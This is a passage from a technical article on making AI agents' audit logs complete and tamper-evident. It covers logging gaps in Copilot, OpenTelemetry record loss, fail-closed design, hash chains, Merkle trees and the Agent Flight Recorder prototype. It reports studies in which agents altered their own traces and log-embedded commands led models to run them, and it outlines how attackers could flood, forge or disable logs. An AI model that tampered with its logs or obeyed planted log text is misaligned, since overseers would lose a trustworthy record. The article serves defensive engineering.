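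Microsoft told Korman that the full fix would arrive on 17 August, and customers didn't have to install anything. Office 365 for IT Pros then tried a similar request, and the audit record listed the files. This is good evidence that Microsoft fixed the reported case, but one test can't rule out that another form of answer still causes the problem.

By Korman's account, Microsoft first refused to assign a CVE, a public identifier for a vulnerability, because it said customers had nothing to install. But Microsoft had promised in its Security Response Center's *Toward greater transparency* (June 2024) to issue CVEs for critical flaws in cloud services whether or not customers had to act. When Korman pointed this out, Microsoft replied that it had rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical". Korman accepts that this is consistent with the policy. On 14 August, Microsoft told him it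 had no plans to inform customers.

Korman objects that the CVE programme's rules also recommend an identifier when someone other than the supplier has to assess the risk. He seems to be right that customers had a risk to assess. An automatic fix corrects only the records Copilot writes afterwards. A company that searched its log in June to find out who had read a confidential file may have reached the wrong conclusion, and it would have no reason to look again.

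The gap may also have lasted a long time, since both Korman and heise report that Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, had publicly described the problem in August 2024. Nobody has published a count of the affected records. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in its database of AI incidents, mentions no direct harm. This is only mildly reassuring, because an investigator would have needed the missing file names to find any.

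### Recording where the effect occurs

The main rule for preventing such gaps is to write the record in the code that performs the action, never from the model's account of it. In Copilot's case, the function that opens a file would record it, since that function handles the file's real name whatever the answer later looks like. In the clerk's agent, the function that hands a message to the mail provider should record the attempt before it connects, with the recipient and a fingerprint of the attachment, then add the provider's response and message ID. The log can also include the model's statement that it emailed Brown, if it is labeled as the model's.

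Logging code that runs close to an action's effect can still record the wrong value. cve.yack.one's *Omission of Security-relevant Information*, a list of vulnerabilities filed under CWE-223, includes a 2026 flaw in the audit system of the FreeBSD operating system. When one program used a debugging feature to run a system call inside another, the kernel recorded the result of a preparatory step instead of the call's result. The audit trail could therefore show success for an operation that had failed.

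Blocked emails have no effect, so the harness still has to record them itself. The rule doesn't protect records written inside the harness against a level 3 attacker.

### Missing records in Copilot Studio

*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) describes a similar problem in Microsoft's tool for building agents. Researchers at Datadog, a monitoring company, created a test agent, carried out administrative actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as audited, and waited 24 hours for the records. Four kinds of action left no records: changing the agent's authentication, changing the settings that control its conversation logging, sharing the agent, and publishing it.

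Actions that people take on an agent also affect how far anyone can trust its log. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users and turned off its conversation logging without leaving an audit record of either change. An attacker would need to be an employee or have an employee's account, but wouldn't need to mislead the model. Ordinary changes by honest staff went unrecorded too. These missing records are the first half of CWE-778, and the remedy is for the service to save each new setting and its audit record in a single operation, so that neither can exist without the other.

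Datadog reported the gap on 2 September 2025. Microsoft rated it "important", and in October Datadog confirmed that all four kinds of action now produced records. But in November two of them, changes to authentication and to conversation logging, no longer produced records reliably. Microsoft worked on another fix, then said in March 2026 that it couldn't reproduce the problem, though Datadog still observed it. A single successful test after a fix is therefore weak evidence that logging will still work months later.

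A product can also leave events out of its log because its developers haven't added logging for them yet. According to Microsoft's customer notice *MC1169075* (2025), Microsoft 365 didn't log when administrators managed Copilot agents, such as by deploying or updating one, until late October 2025. According to another Microsoft page, the log doesn't cover Copilot interactions in Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, when transcripts are off. Gaps like these do less damage if the vendor documents them, because an auditor then knows that someone may have deployed an agent in September 2025 even if that month's log shows no deployments.

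Public vulnerability lists give little idea of how common such gaps are in agent products. CVELogic lists 24 vulnerabilities under CWE-778, mostly in ordinary products such as databases, storage systems and a medical ventilator. None of the twelve that cve.yack.one lists under CWE-223 is in an AI agent. These counts don't show that the defect is rare in agents, because both lists include only flaws with a CVE, and the Copilot flaw never received one.

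## What happens when the logger fails or is switched off

A harness that sends every action to its logger can still lose records if the logger runs out of space or crashes, or if someone turns it off. The developer has to decide whether the agent should then carry on without recording its actions (*fail-open*) or stop (*fail-closed*). Developers who don't consider this will often get a fail-open agent, because widely used logging libraries work that way.

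OpenTelemetry bases its error-handling rules on the assumption that "users would prefer to lose telemetry data" rather than have the library significantly change how their application behaves. This makes sense for monitoring, where a crash caused by the logging library would be worse than a gap in a chart, but less sense for an audit log.

### Full queues

OpenTelemetry's batching processor queues records in the harness's memory. An *exporter* then sends them in batches to a *collector*, a separate service that receives them. Under the defaults in OpenTelemetry's current *Logs SDK* specification, the queue holds up to 2,048 records and each batch up to 512. The processor waits one second between exports and cancels any export that takes longer than 30 seconds. If the queue is full, the processor drops records.

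Suppose a burst of N records arrives faster than the processor can clear them. If the queue was empty at the start, and E records leave it before the burst ends, the number lost is

L = N − 2,048 − E

or zero if the result is negative. Take a platform that runs many agents in one process and produces 10,000 records in a second. If no batch leaves the queue in that second, it loses 7,952 records, or about 80%. If one full batch leaves, it loses 7,440.

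Some versions of the library clear the queue faster. In the version for the Go programming language, the *batch span processor*, which handles traces, sends waiting batches one after another without a delay. If each batch took 100 milliseconds to send, the processor would send ten during the burst and the loss would fall to 2,832 records. At 50 milliseconds per batch, the platform would lose no records.

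The clerk's forty reminders produce only 80 records, too few to fill the queue. But the harness may put its ordinary operational messages in the same queue, and an attacker who steers tool calls (level 2) could flood it with harmless records just before a harmful action. Audit records should therefore have their own queue. The harness should also number each record before queueing it, so that a gap in the numbers shows how many records are missing. If the latest records are missing, the gap appears only when another record gets through.

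Developers can also make the harness wait until the queue has space. OpenTelemetry's *batch_span_processor.go* has an option to do this instead of dropping traces, although according to a comment in the code, blocking can severely affect performance. An agent already spends much of its time waiting for the model, so short pauses would probably affect it less than a busy web server.

### Unreachable collectors, crashes and full disks

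Records can be lost when the collector is down, even if the queue has room. OpenTelemetry makes the exporter responsible for retries and advises against retrying in the processor, so a batch is lost if the exporter stops trying to send it without saving a copy.

If an agent writes two records a second while its collector is unreachable for ten minutes, it produces 1,200 records. If every export attempt fails at the 30-second limit, each attempt loses about 60 of them. When the collector returns, at most about 120 records can still reach it, those in the current attempt and those waiting behind it. The rest are lost even though the queue was never more than about 3% full.

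Changing the time limit may not help, because some versions of the library ignore the setting. According to *environment variables* in OpenTelemetry's Python documentation, the log export timeout variable "currently does nothing".

If the harness crashes, it loses everything in memory. With the default settings, this could be 2,048 records in the queue and another 512 in the batch being sent. A lightly used agent would more likely lose about the last second of its log, or the last five seconds of its traces, which have a longer default delay. Those seconds may well include whatever caused the crash. An orderly shutdown is safer because the processor tries to send the remaining records first.

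Writing each record straight to a file avoids the queue, but the disk can fill up. The harness then has to stop logging or overwrite its oldest records. Overwriting keeps the log current but lets an attacker erase evidence by generating enough new records. The log should at least have its own storage volume, so that files the agent downloads can't fill it.

### Errors that nobody sees

OpenTelemetry's rules forbid the library from throwing unhandled exceptions while the application is running. An *exception* is the signal a program raises when an operation fails, and an unhandled one can end the program. If the exporter can't reach the collector, for example, the harness should not receive an exception. The function that passes a record to the processor returns no value, so the harness can't tell from the call whether the processor kept the record.

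Callbacks can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer's logging callback cannot encode an unusual character in a customer's name. If the framework catches the exception and continues, the agent sends the email without logging it. The fault depends on the email's content, so the log would omit every email that includes that name. An attacker who only supplies text (level 1) might be able to trigger it.

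If the callback can't write the full record, it should write a minimal one with the tool's name, the time and a fingerprint of the raw arguments. If that also fails, the harness should apply the developer's chosen rule for logging failures.

OpenTelemetry offers ways to notice these problems. Its libraries should log the errors they suppress, and developers can install a stricter error handler. OpenTelemetry's *Self-Observability* also calls for the libraries to report on the state of their processors and exporters. That part of the specification is still in development, and reporting during startup and shutdown is only best-effort. A count of dropped records is most useful if it reaches someone outside the harness, because the fault that stops the log may also stop the count.

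### Who can switch the log off

An operator may turn logging off for a good reason, such as a test run, but the agent may also have the permissions to do so. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variable Specification* includes one setting that replaces the library with a version that does nothing, and another that leaves the logs without an exporter. The harness reads such settings when it starts, often from a file stored with its code. If one of the agent's tools can write to that file, a level 2 attacker may be able to turn off logging from the next restart.

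When logging is switched off, the log looks the same as that of an idle agent. The library reports no error because nothing has failed. The switch-off may also go unrecorded, as it did in Datadog's tests of Copilot Studio.

A separate account should therefore own the logging settings, and the agent's account should have read-only access to them. At each start, the harness should record the active settings and refuse to run if audit logging is off. OpenTelemetry's rules allow this because they let a library stop the application at startup over a bad configuration. The recorder can also send a *heartbeat*, a short record sent at fixed intervals even when the agent is idle, so that the collector can raise an alarm if the records stop.

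The Linux audit system, which records events from inside the kernel, has stronger protection. An administrator can lock the audit configuration until the next reboot, and the kernel then denies and records any attempt to change it, according to the *auditctl(8)* manual page. An in-process logger can't protect itself this well against an attacker who runs code with the harness's permissions (level 3), because that code can alter the logger in memory without changing any setting.

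### Recording before acting

If a harness records an email only after sending it, a crash in between leaves the email without a record. *Write-ahead recording* closes this gap. Before contacting the mail provider, the harness stores an *intent record* of what it is about to do. It then sends the email and stores an *outcome record* with the provider's response. Databases use a similar order to recover from crashes, but an unfinished database change can be undone, unlike a sent email.

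The aim is to maintain an *invariant*, a condition that holds at every moment:

> For every effect e, there is a record r that identifies e, and r is durable before e becomes visible outside the agent.

A record is *durable* if it survives the failures the developer has planned for. A record held only in the harness's memory is lost if the harness crashes. A record handed to the operating system normally survives that crash, but a power cut can destroy it unless the operating system has already written it to disk. To survive the loss of the whole machine, the record needs a copy elsewhere.

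What a crash leaves behind depends on when it happens:

| When the harness crashes | What the log contains | What happened to the email |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intent record is durable | Nothing, or a damaged last line | The harness did not send it |
| After the intent record, before contacting the provider | Intent only | The harness did not send it |
| While waiting for the provider's answer | Intent only | The provider may or may not have accepted it |
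| After the answer, before the outcome record is durable | Intent only | The provider accepted or rejected it |
| After the outcome record is durable | Intent and outcome | The outcome record gives the provider's answer |

An intent without an outcome therefore means that the email may have gone out. The auditor should not count it as sent or unsent until the mail provider's records show which it was. To allow this check, the harness should choose the message ID first, then include it in both the intent record and the email. If the provider's records for that hour are complete and don't contain the ID, the provider never accepted the email.

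The harness should make the same check when it restarts and record the result before it tries again. If it instead resends every email that lacks an outcome record, Cole may receive two reminders.

The position of these unfinished entries can help an auditor work out their cause. A crash explains a few at the end of a run, one for each action in progress. It doesn't explain one in the middle of a run if the harness went on to complete and record many later actions. In that case, the auditor should suspect that the logger failed or that someone removed the outcome from the log.

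Write-ahead recording makes the log a complete record of attempts, but some entries will be for emails that never went out. Those entries are still accurate, because an intent record marks an attempt, whether or not the email was sent. The invariant holds only if the harness records every effect separately. Unlogged code paths, scripts with many effects, and a level 3 attacker who sends email without writing an intent all break it.

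OpenTelemetry's batching processor can't maintain the invariant on its own, because the harness can't check whether the processor kept a given record. The harness can trigger an immediate send of all queued records, and the library should then report success or failure. But the send can succeed even if the processor has already dropped the intent record because its queue was full. It is safer for the harness to write the intent record to disk itself and wait for the write to finish before acting. This wait is usually far shorter than a call to the model. OpenTelemetry can still forward a copy of the record.

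### Fail-open or fail-closed

Write-ahead recording is fail-closed for new actions, because the harness must not act if it can't store the intent. If it stores the intent but can't store the outcome, the action may already have happened (an email may have been sent, for example), so the harness can only stop before the next action.

Failing open makes the most sense when stopping the agent would do more harm than a missing record. If an agent alerts nurses to a patient's condition, the hospital would probably want it to keep running even when its log disk is full. For the clerk's agent, an hour's delay does little harm, but an unrecorded leak of invoices could be serious. Failing open also gives an attacker a reason to disable the log first.

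A common objection to fail-closed designs is that anyone who can stop the log can also stop the service. An outsider might do this without access to the machine, by sending the agent enough long documents to fill its log. Ordinary faults would also stop the service, so maintenance on the collector could delay every reminder at the end of the month.

Fail-closed logging does create a new way to interrupt the agent. But the clerk would soon notice that reminders had stopped, while a leak that left no record might never be noticed. The developer can also make interruptions much rarer by storing records locally in reserved space during an outage and stopping only the actions that most need a record.

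With local spooling, the harness writes each record to its own disk and a separate program forwards it to the collector when the connection allows, so a collector outage doesn't stop the agent. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) includes a similar arrangement under control AU-4, in which the first store holds logs only until the system can transfer them elsewhere.

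At 100 records a second, OpenTelemetry's default queue would fill in about 20 seconds if nothing left it. At the same rate, a 10-gigabyte spool would take almost 28 hours to fill if each record were one kilobyte, but a level 3 attacker may be able to change the spooled records before they leave the machine.

An operator can reserve storage that only the log can use. CIP's *CR2.10 Response to audit process failure*, guidance from a project that maintains Linux for industrial systems, describes this reserved storage and recommends an alert when it is nearly full. The harness should stop accepting new actions while the log still has room to record the outcomes of those in progress. Limiting how much each agent can write also helps, because one flooded agent could otherwise use up the space for all of them.

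If the log fails, only consequential actions should fail closed, meaning that they are blocked until logging works again. The clerk's agent could still draft reminders, but it would have to wait before sending them. Payments, deletions and changes to permissions should also be blocked. The developer should classify tools by the worst they can do, rather than by their usual purpose. For example, an attacker can use a tool that fetches web pages to leak data by putting the data in the requested address. The classification should not depend on the model, since an attacker could influence its answer.

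A determined attacker might still be able to stop the reminders for a while. For actions that nobody can undo, that risk seems worth accepting to make sure every one is recorded.

### What AU-5 requires

When audit logging fails, control AU-5 in SP 800-53 requires an organization to alert named people or roles within a set time and take any additional actions it has chosen. NIST lists options such as shutting down the system, overwriting the oldest records, and stopping the generation of new ones. The organization may also choose to do nothing beyond the alert. A fail-open agent can therefore satisfy AU-5, as long as the alert reaches the named people or roles in time.

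Five optional enhancements go further:

| Enhancement | What it adds |
|---|---|
| AU-5(1) | A warning when log storage reaches a set percentage of its capacity |
| AU-5(2) | Real-time alerts for chosen kinds of failure |
| AU-5(3) | Limits on network traffic, with the excess delayed or rejected |
| AU-5(4) | Full or partial shutdown, or a reduced mode of operation, unless another way of logging exists |
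| AU-5(5) | A substitute way of logging when the main one fails |

AU-5(4) fits the selective approach well because an agent that can draft emails but not send them is in a reduced mode. The substitute in AU-5(5) may offer only some of the main log's functions, so a short local record of the recipient, time and fingerprint could qualify.

NIST also publishes *baselines*, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. CSF Tools' reference page *AU-5* shows that all three include the basic control, but only the high baseline adds the storage warning and real-time alerts. None includes the traffic limits, the shutdown or the substitute log, so a company that wants its agent to fail closed has to add that requirement itself. NIST's most recent update to the catalogue, in August 2025, doesn't list AU-5 among its changes.

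### The Linux audit system's failure modes

Linux lets the administrator choose what the kernel does when it can't deliver an audit record, for example because too many are waiting or memory has run out. Grubb (2015), in *AUDIT_SET_FAILURE(3)*, describes three modes:

- *Silent*: the kernel skips the record, reports nothing and continues.
- *Printk*, the default: the kernel writes the record to its ordinary message log instead.
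- *Panic*: the kernel halts the machine, so that nobody can use it while it is losing audit events.

*auditctl(8)* suggests that secure environments will probably want the panic setting. That may suit a machine that runs only one sensitive agent. On a shared server, a panic would stop every other program too, so a developer who only wants to stop the agent's emails when logging fails should build that rule into the harness or a gateway.

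When its queue is full, the kernel can wait instead of failing immediately. By default, the queue holds 64 records, and the kernel waits 60 seconds before adding more. It also counts the records it discards when the queue overflows. An auditor should ask for this count, but an administrator can reset it, so a count of zero is meaningful only if something outside the machine has been collecting the values.

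Panic mode applies only to the kernel, as Grubb explained in *What constitutes -f failure?*, a 2013 reply on the audit system's mailing list. Separate settings govern errors in the *audit daemon*, the background program that receives the records and writes them to disk. A machine set to panic could keep running with a full log disk if the administrator hasn't also configured the daemon to stop the machine.

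## Altered and forged records, and what hash chains can prove

Someone may change a record after it safely reaches the log. An attacker who wants to hide an email to a stranger can delete its record, replace the address, or bury it among false records. How hard this is depends first on who can write to the log file.

### Who can write to the log file

According to Pirch and colleagues, most agents keep a simple JSON log that their own tools and extensions can overwrite. Log tampering succeeded on three of the four agents they attacked. They counted an attack as successful if it worked within three attempts, so the result shows that tampering was possible but not how often it would work. The exception was Nanobot, a deliberately small agent. It has no special protection for its log, but the researchers had switched on its optional sandbox, which may explain why the attacks failed. Qin, Schmotz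 and colleagues reported in *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (September 2026) that nine of ten tested agents could alter their own traces when they ran with full access.

Operating systems have long restricted who can change a log. File permissions limit which accounts can write to the log folder. An *append-only* attribute lets programs add to a file but not change or remove what is already there. *Mandatory access control* enforces rules that the administrator sets for the whole system and that a file's owner can't relax.

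These protections help the email agent only if its tools have fewer permissions than its logger. Suppose the agent has a command tool that runs under the harness's account, and the log file is append-only. An attacker who runs commands through that tool (level 3) can't remove Monday's records, but can add a record of an email that nobody sent. Moving the recorder to its own account removes the attacker's direct access to the file, but an attacker who controls the harness can still send the recorder false records. An attacker with administrator rights (level 4) can remove the append-only attribute.

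### Forged records in an attacker's text

An attacker with no access to the file may still be able to forge a record, because outsiders write some of the text that goes into the log. The email agent might log a customer's name, the title of an invoice or an error message from a website. Suppose the harness writes each record as a line of plain text and copies the invoice title into it unchanged. If the title contains a line break, anyone reading the log will see two records, and the second could list an approval that no clerk gave. The log then fails on occurrence, although the attacker only supplied text (level 1).

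The main remedy is *escaping*, which replaces special characters with codes that have no effect on the log's structure. A standard JSON encoder does this automatically, so a line break in an invoice title stays inside the title field. Developers lose this protection if they build each line by joining pieces of text by hand. Binary formats such as CBOR instead store the length of each piece of text before the text itself, so no character in the text can end the field early.

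Typed fields add a further check. If the approval field accepts only an identifier from the authorization server, an invoice title can't end up there. The log viewer must also keep the fields apart, because turning the codes back into line breaks would recreate the forgery on screen.

A log that uses fingerprints also needs a *canonical encoding*, which gives each record exactly one representation in bytes. JSON allows the same fields in any order and the same number in several notations. Each variant has a different fingerprint, so an accurate copy of a record could fail verification. The encoding must also mark where each field ends. Otherwise, account 12 with invoice 3 would produce the same bytes as account 1 with invoice 23, and the two records would share a fingerprint.

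Fingerprints alone don't prevent forgery through text. The recorder itself writes the false record, so the record gets a valid fingerprint, as the invented sentences did in the *Hearsay* experiment.

### Log text that misleads a model

Escaping keeps an attacker's text in its field, but a language model that reads the log may still follow that text as an instruction. Shah (2026) tested this in *LogJack* with agents that read cloud logs to diagnose faults. An attacker can easily get text into such logs because applications often record the input that caused an error along with the error message.

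Shah prepared 42 logs and reports, of which 32 contained a planted command and 10 were harmless controls. Eight models each read every item five times under each of three system prompts, which gave 160 attack trials per model and prompt. The test harness intercepted the commands, so none of them ran.

One prompt told the models they could run commands to investigate and fix problems. Under this prompt, the share of trials in which a model's first dangerous command exactly copied the planted one ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt told the models to report their findings without fixing anything, Llama's rate fell to 30.0%, and every other model's was below 2%.

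Llama also issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials with the harmless controls, so part of its headline rate reflects a general tendency to run commands it reads. Sonnet's 0% counts only exact copies, and Sonnet issued some other dangerous command in 19.4% of the attack trials. Shah wrote the test items by hand, classified the commands with unvalidated text patterns, and tested no production agents. The tests took place in April 2026, so newer models may behave differently.

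Anyone who has a model review agent logs should plan for the possibility that planted text can cause it to give a false audit verdict, although *LogJack* didn't test this. The reviewing model should have no tools that can change anything, and ordinary code should verify the fingerprints and count the records. Input filters would be a weak substitute. Each of the three that Shah tested on log text caught at most one of the 32 attacks, although they detected the same instructions without the surrounding log text.

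### A hash chain on three records

Suppose the log contains three records: r₁ for the email to Adams, r₂ for Brown and r₃ for Cole. Let H be a cryptographic hash function. The recorder computes a fingerprint for each record from the record itself and the fingerprint before it, starting from zero:

h₁ = H(0, r₁)

h₂ = H(h₁, r₂)

h₃ = H(h₂, r₃)

It stores each fingerprint next to its record. To verify the log, an auditor recalculates the fingerprints and compares them with the stored ones.

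If someone changes Brown's address in r₂, the h₂ that the auditor computes no longer matches the stored one. Replacing the stored h₂ as well only moves the mismatch to h₃, because the recorder computed h₃ from the old value. Deleting Brown's record or swapping two records also causes a mismatch. But deleting Cole's record leaves a valid log of two emails, because no later record depends on it.

A more serious weakness is that anyone who can write to the whole file can change r₂, recompute h₂ and h₃, and store the new values, because the calculation requires no secret. The altered log will then pass verification. On its own, an unkeyed chain reveals only accidental damage and changes by someone who didn't or couldn't recompute the hashes.

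The recorder can use a secret key to make this harder. A *message authentication code* (MAC) is a fingerprint that nobody can compute without the key. An intruder who gets the file but not the key can't repair the chain after changing the file. For an in-process log, however, the key is usually in the harness's memory or settings, where a level 3 attacker can read it. Digital signatures have the same weakness if the signing key is kept there. The company itself (level 5) already has the key.

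### Keys that change with every record

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) proposed a way to protect old records even if an attacker later takes over the machine and finds the current key. The recorder uses a new key for each record and destroys the old one.

The recorder starts with a secret key, A₁, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For record number j, it then does the following:

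1. It encrypts the record with a key that it derives from Aⱼ and the record's type.
2. It computes a chain fingerprint, Yⱼ, from the previous fingerprint, the encrypted record and the record's type.
3. It computes a MAC of Yⱼ with the key Aⱼ and stores it with the record.
4. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ.

Suppose an attacker takes over the machine just after the recorder finishes Cole's record. The only key left in memory is A₄. To falsify Brown's record, the attacker would need A₂, but computing it from A₄ would require reversing the hash function, which is infeasible. The trusted machine still has A₁, so it can compute every later key and check every MAC. The encryption also stops the attacker from reading the old records.

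If the attacker arrives before step 4 is complete, A₃ is still in memory and Cole's record is unprotected. This timing matters for agents because a level 3 attacker often gets in through a command that the harness runs. The harness should write an intent record for the command and move to the next key before running it. An auditor can then tell if the attacker falsifies the record of the command that let them in, which may be the most useful record in the log.

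An attacker can still delete log records. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that cryptography can't prevent this, only make it detectable once the trusted machine sees the log. In their design, a finished log ends with a closing record, and an attacker can't create a valid one at an earlier position without an old key. A log that lacks a closing record is therefore suspicious, but a crash also leaves a log without one.

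The scheme also relies on the recorder erasing its old keys completely. This can be difficult, since some programming languages leave copies of data in memory, and a virtual machine snapshot could preserve a key that the recorder later erased.

The trusted machine can compute every key, so it could forge any record. If the company runs that machine, the scheme offers no protection against the company. In a message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey says a later version by Jason Holt, which uses digital signatures, is far more practical. Kelsey adds that such logs work only if the machine records events accurately from the start. An attacker who controls the machine can make it write false records.

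Schneier and Kelsey point out that none of this is necessary if the recorder has a fast, reliable and constant connection to the trusted machine, because it can send each record there immediately. Many agents have a network connection most of the time because they need one to reach the model. For these agents, evolving keys are mainly useful for protecting records that are waiting on the local disk during an outage.

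### Merkle trees

To check Brown's record against the latest fingerprint of a long chain, an auditor has to work through everything the recorder wrote after it. A *Merkle tree* makes the check much shorter by hashing records in pairs. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, a 2019 blog post, explains how to build one. Suppose the log has a fourth record, for an email to Evans:

1. The recorder hashes each record separately, which gives a, b, c and d.
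2. It hashes these in pairs, which gives H(a, b) and H(c, d).
3. It hashes the two results together to get the top hash, T = H(H(a, b), H(c, d)).

To prove that Brown's record is in the log, the company gives the auditor the record and two hashes, a and H(c, d). The auditor computes b from the record, computes H(a, b), hashes that with H(c, d), and compares the result with T. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three emails.

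Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, a log of a million records needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

The tree also makes it possible to prove that an earlier version of the log is the beginning of the current one. In an example from *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), a reader remembers the top hash from when the log had seven records. Six hashes are enough to show that the current log of 13 records begins with the same seven. So the company can't drop a record undetected from the part the reader has already checked.

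Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, require both kinds of proof from any logger that its users don't trust. According to their slides, their tree-based log could handle more than 1,750 events a second, which is probably more than most agents need. They also stress the importance of auditing in the slides. A company that rewrites its log can build a new tree as easily as a new chain, so someone has to keep the old top hash and compare it with the current one.

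### Checkpoints and write-once storage

The old top hash and the number of records it covers make up a checkpoint. A simple chain can have checkpoints too. After the email to Cole, the recorder could send the number 3 and the fingerprint h₃ to an outside party. If someone later deletes Brown's record and recomputes the chain, the third fingerprint will no longer be h₃. The auditor can use the number to find which fingerprint to compare once the log has grown, and to check whether the log has become shorter than it was at the checkpoint.

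Checkpoints and evolving keys protect different records. Suppose the recorder stores checkpoints at 10:00 and 11:00. A level 3 attacker takes over at 10:30 and falsifies records before the 11:00 checkpoint. The table shows which changes an auditor could detect.

| Falsified record | Unkeyed chain | Chain with one fixed key | Evolving keys | Unkeyed chain with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, written at 9:50 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
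| Brown, written at 10:10 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cole, written at 10:40 | No | No | No | No |

Evolving keys protect more of the log against this attacker, because they cover everything up to the takeover. But the company itself could have kept a copy of the first key and used it to rewrite the whole log. Checkpoints are stronger against the company, because it can't change a checkpoint that a customer already has. A developer can use both, and can store checkpoints more often to shorten the unprotected period.

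The recorder should be able to add checkpoints but not replace old ones. Otherwise an attacker who takes over the machine could replace the checkpoints along with the log. The outside party should also raise an alarm if an expected checkpoint doesn't arrive.

A dishonest company might show one version of the log to a customer and another to its auditor, with valid proofs for both. It would have to maintain both versions indefinitely, because each reader expects the log to extend what they have already seen. The customer and auditor can expose the deception by comparing checkpoints. If the company signs each checkpoint, it can't easily deny having issued both.

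A checkpoint can show that a record has changed, but it can't restore the original. That requires another copy, preferably on *write-once storage*, which can't be overwritten. Schneier and Kelsey list recordable CDs, write-once disks and paper printouts, and mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Cloud storage services offer similar protection by blocking deletion until a set date. Write-once storage keeps false records as well as true ones, so it doesn't help if an attacker already controlled the recorder.

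### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a chain, Merkle trees and checkpoints in a prototype for agents. Each record has eight fields, shown here with the reminder to Brown as an example:

| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | Email invoice 14 to Brown |
| Policy evaluation | The rules applied, their version and the result | Brown is on the customer list, so the email may go out |
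| Human approval | Who approved the action, when, and what they saw | The clerk, at 10:13 |
| Execution | The exact call that ran | The message as the mail provider received it |
| Effects | The result, change or error | The provider's message ID |
| Context provenance | The sources the agent used, with fingerprints, and the environment | Invoice 14, in the live system |
| Code provenance | Fingerprints of the agent's program, tools and extensions | The version of the mail tool |
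| Delegation provenance | Which other agent requested the action, and with what authority | None, because the clerk asked directly |

Separate fields for intent and execution let an investigator see whether the message changed between the model's request and the sending. The context field can help them find the document that contained a prompt injection. The design leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between providers and their contracts may forbid logging it. This conflicts with the Singapore guidance that developers should record reasoning.

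The recorder encodes each record in a canonical form of CBOR and adds it to a hash chain. In the main tests, it built a Merkle tree from every 100 records. It then combines the tree's top hash, Mₜ, with the result from the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

Finally, it publishes the 32-byte result on a public *blockchain*, a shared ledger that many computers maintain so that no single party can easily rewrite it. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next result no longer matches.

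The advantage of storing checkpoints on a blockchain is that two companies in a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust with them. If the companies have agreed on someone, Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that an ordinary timestamping service or public log may be cheaper and simpler. They consider hash chains with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.

Their threat model assumes that an attacker takes over the agent's machine at some point and then edits, deletes or reorders records, or *forks* the log by showing different continuations to different readers. Like Schneier and Kelsey, they do not guarantee that records written after the takeover are true.

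#### What it costs

The full system takes a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The paper's measurements show that these are totals, although it describes them as overhead. In the same test, plain JSON logging took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. An agent spends far longer than that waiting for a model or a mail server. The record that completes a batch takes longer, about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder also prepares and signs the checkpoint.

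Publishing the checkpoints would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers measured the computation required on a test network but assumed the prices, so the real cost could be quite different. With one checkpoint per batch of 100 events and one event a second, up to 100 seconds of records have no checkpoint. Batches of ten would cut this to ten seconds but raise the cost on the low-cost network to about $23 per 100,000 events.

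Fast hashing also helps attackers. At 48 microseconds per record, an attacker could recompute an unkeyed chain of a million records in less than a minute.

#### How well it detects tampering

Bindschaedler and colleagues tried each kind of tampering at ten positions in a synthetic log of 10,000 events. The full system detected all four kinds every time, with no false alarms. The weaker versions show what each part contributes:

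| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With checkpoints on the blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed one edit and one deletion, both affecting the last record, just as it would miss the deletion of Cole's record in the three-record example.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because each percentage comes from ten attempts in a single run. Any correct implementation should also pass, since the detection follows from the mathematics. The chain's 90% score implies that the simulated attacker didn't recompute the later fingerprints, because doing so would have left the chain unbroken. The fork test comes closer to this case because each branch is valid on its own, and the versions without outside checkpoints detected no forks.

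Most of the workload was synthetic too. The only real agent activity was 38 events from five runs of a coding agent, which the researchers used to measure overhead, not detection.

Another test measured how easily an investigator can find the right records. A text search of the plain log for a particular safety check returned 79 matches, only one of which was correct. A search of the typed fields returned only the correct record. The researchers designed both the incident and the queries, so the difference may be smaller in practice, but it suggests that typed fields help with searching as well as preventing forgery.

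#### Privacy and missing records

Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt the contents of each event with a separate key and store them apart from the fingerprints. An auditor investigating three emails out of a thousand then needs only three keys and can't read the others. The company can also make a batch of old contents unreadable by destroying its keys, including the one from which the individual keys are derived. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether this would satisfy European data protection law. If the company loses every copy of the encrypted contents, the blockchain can still show that the company committed to a record, but not what the record contained.

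They explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because the recorder cannot capture an email that bypasses it. The agent also keeps working when the blockchain is unavailable, so the unprotected period grows until the connection returns. A company could deliberately extend this period by delaying its checkpoints, and only an outside party watching for them would notice.

### halo-record and PRISM

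halo-record is an open-source Python package that developers can add to an existing agent with one line of code. It writes each action as a line of canonical JSON in an unkeyed SHA-256 chain, so anyone can verify the log without a secret. It replaces the original arguments with a hash and a redacted summary, so the log may not show who received an email.

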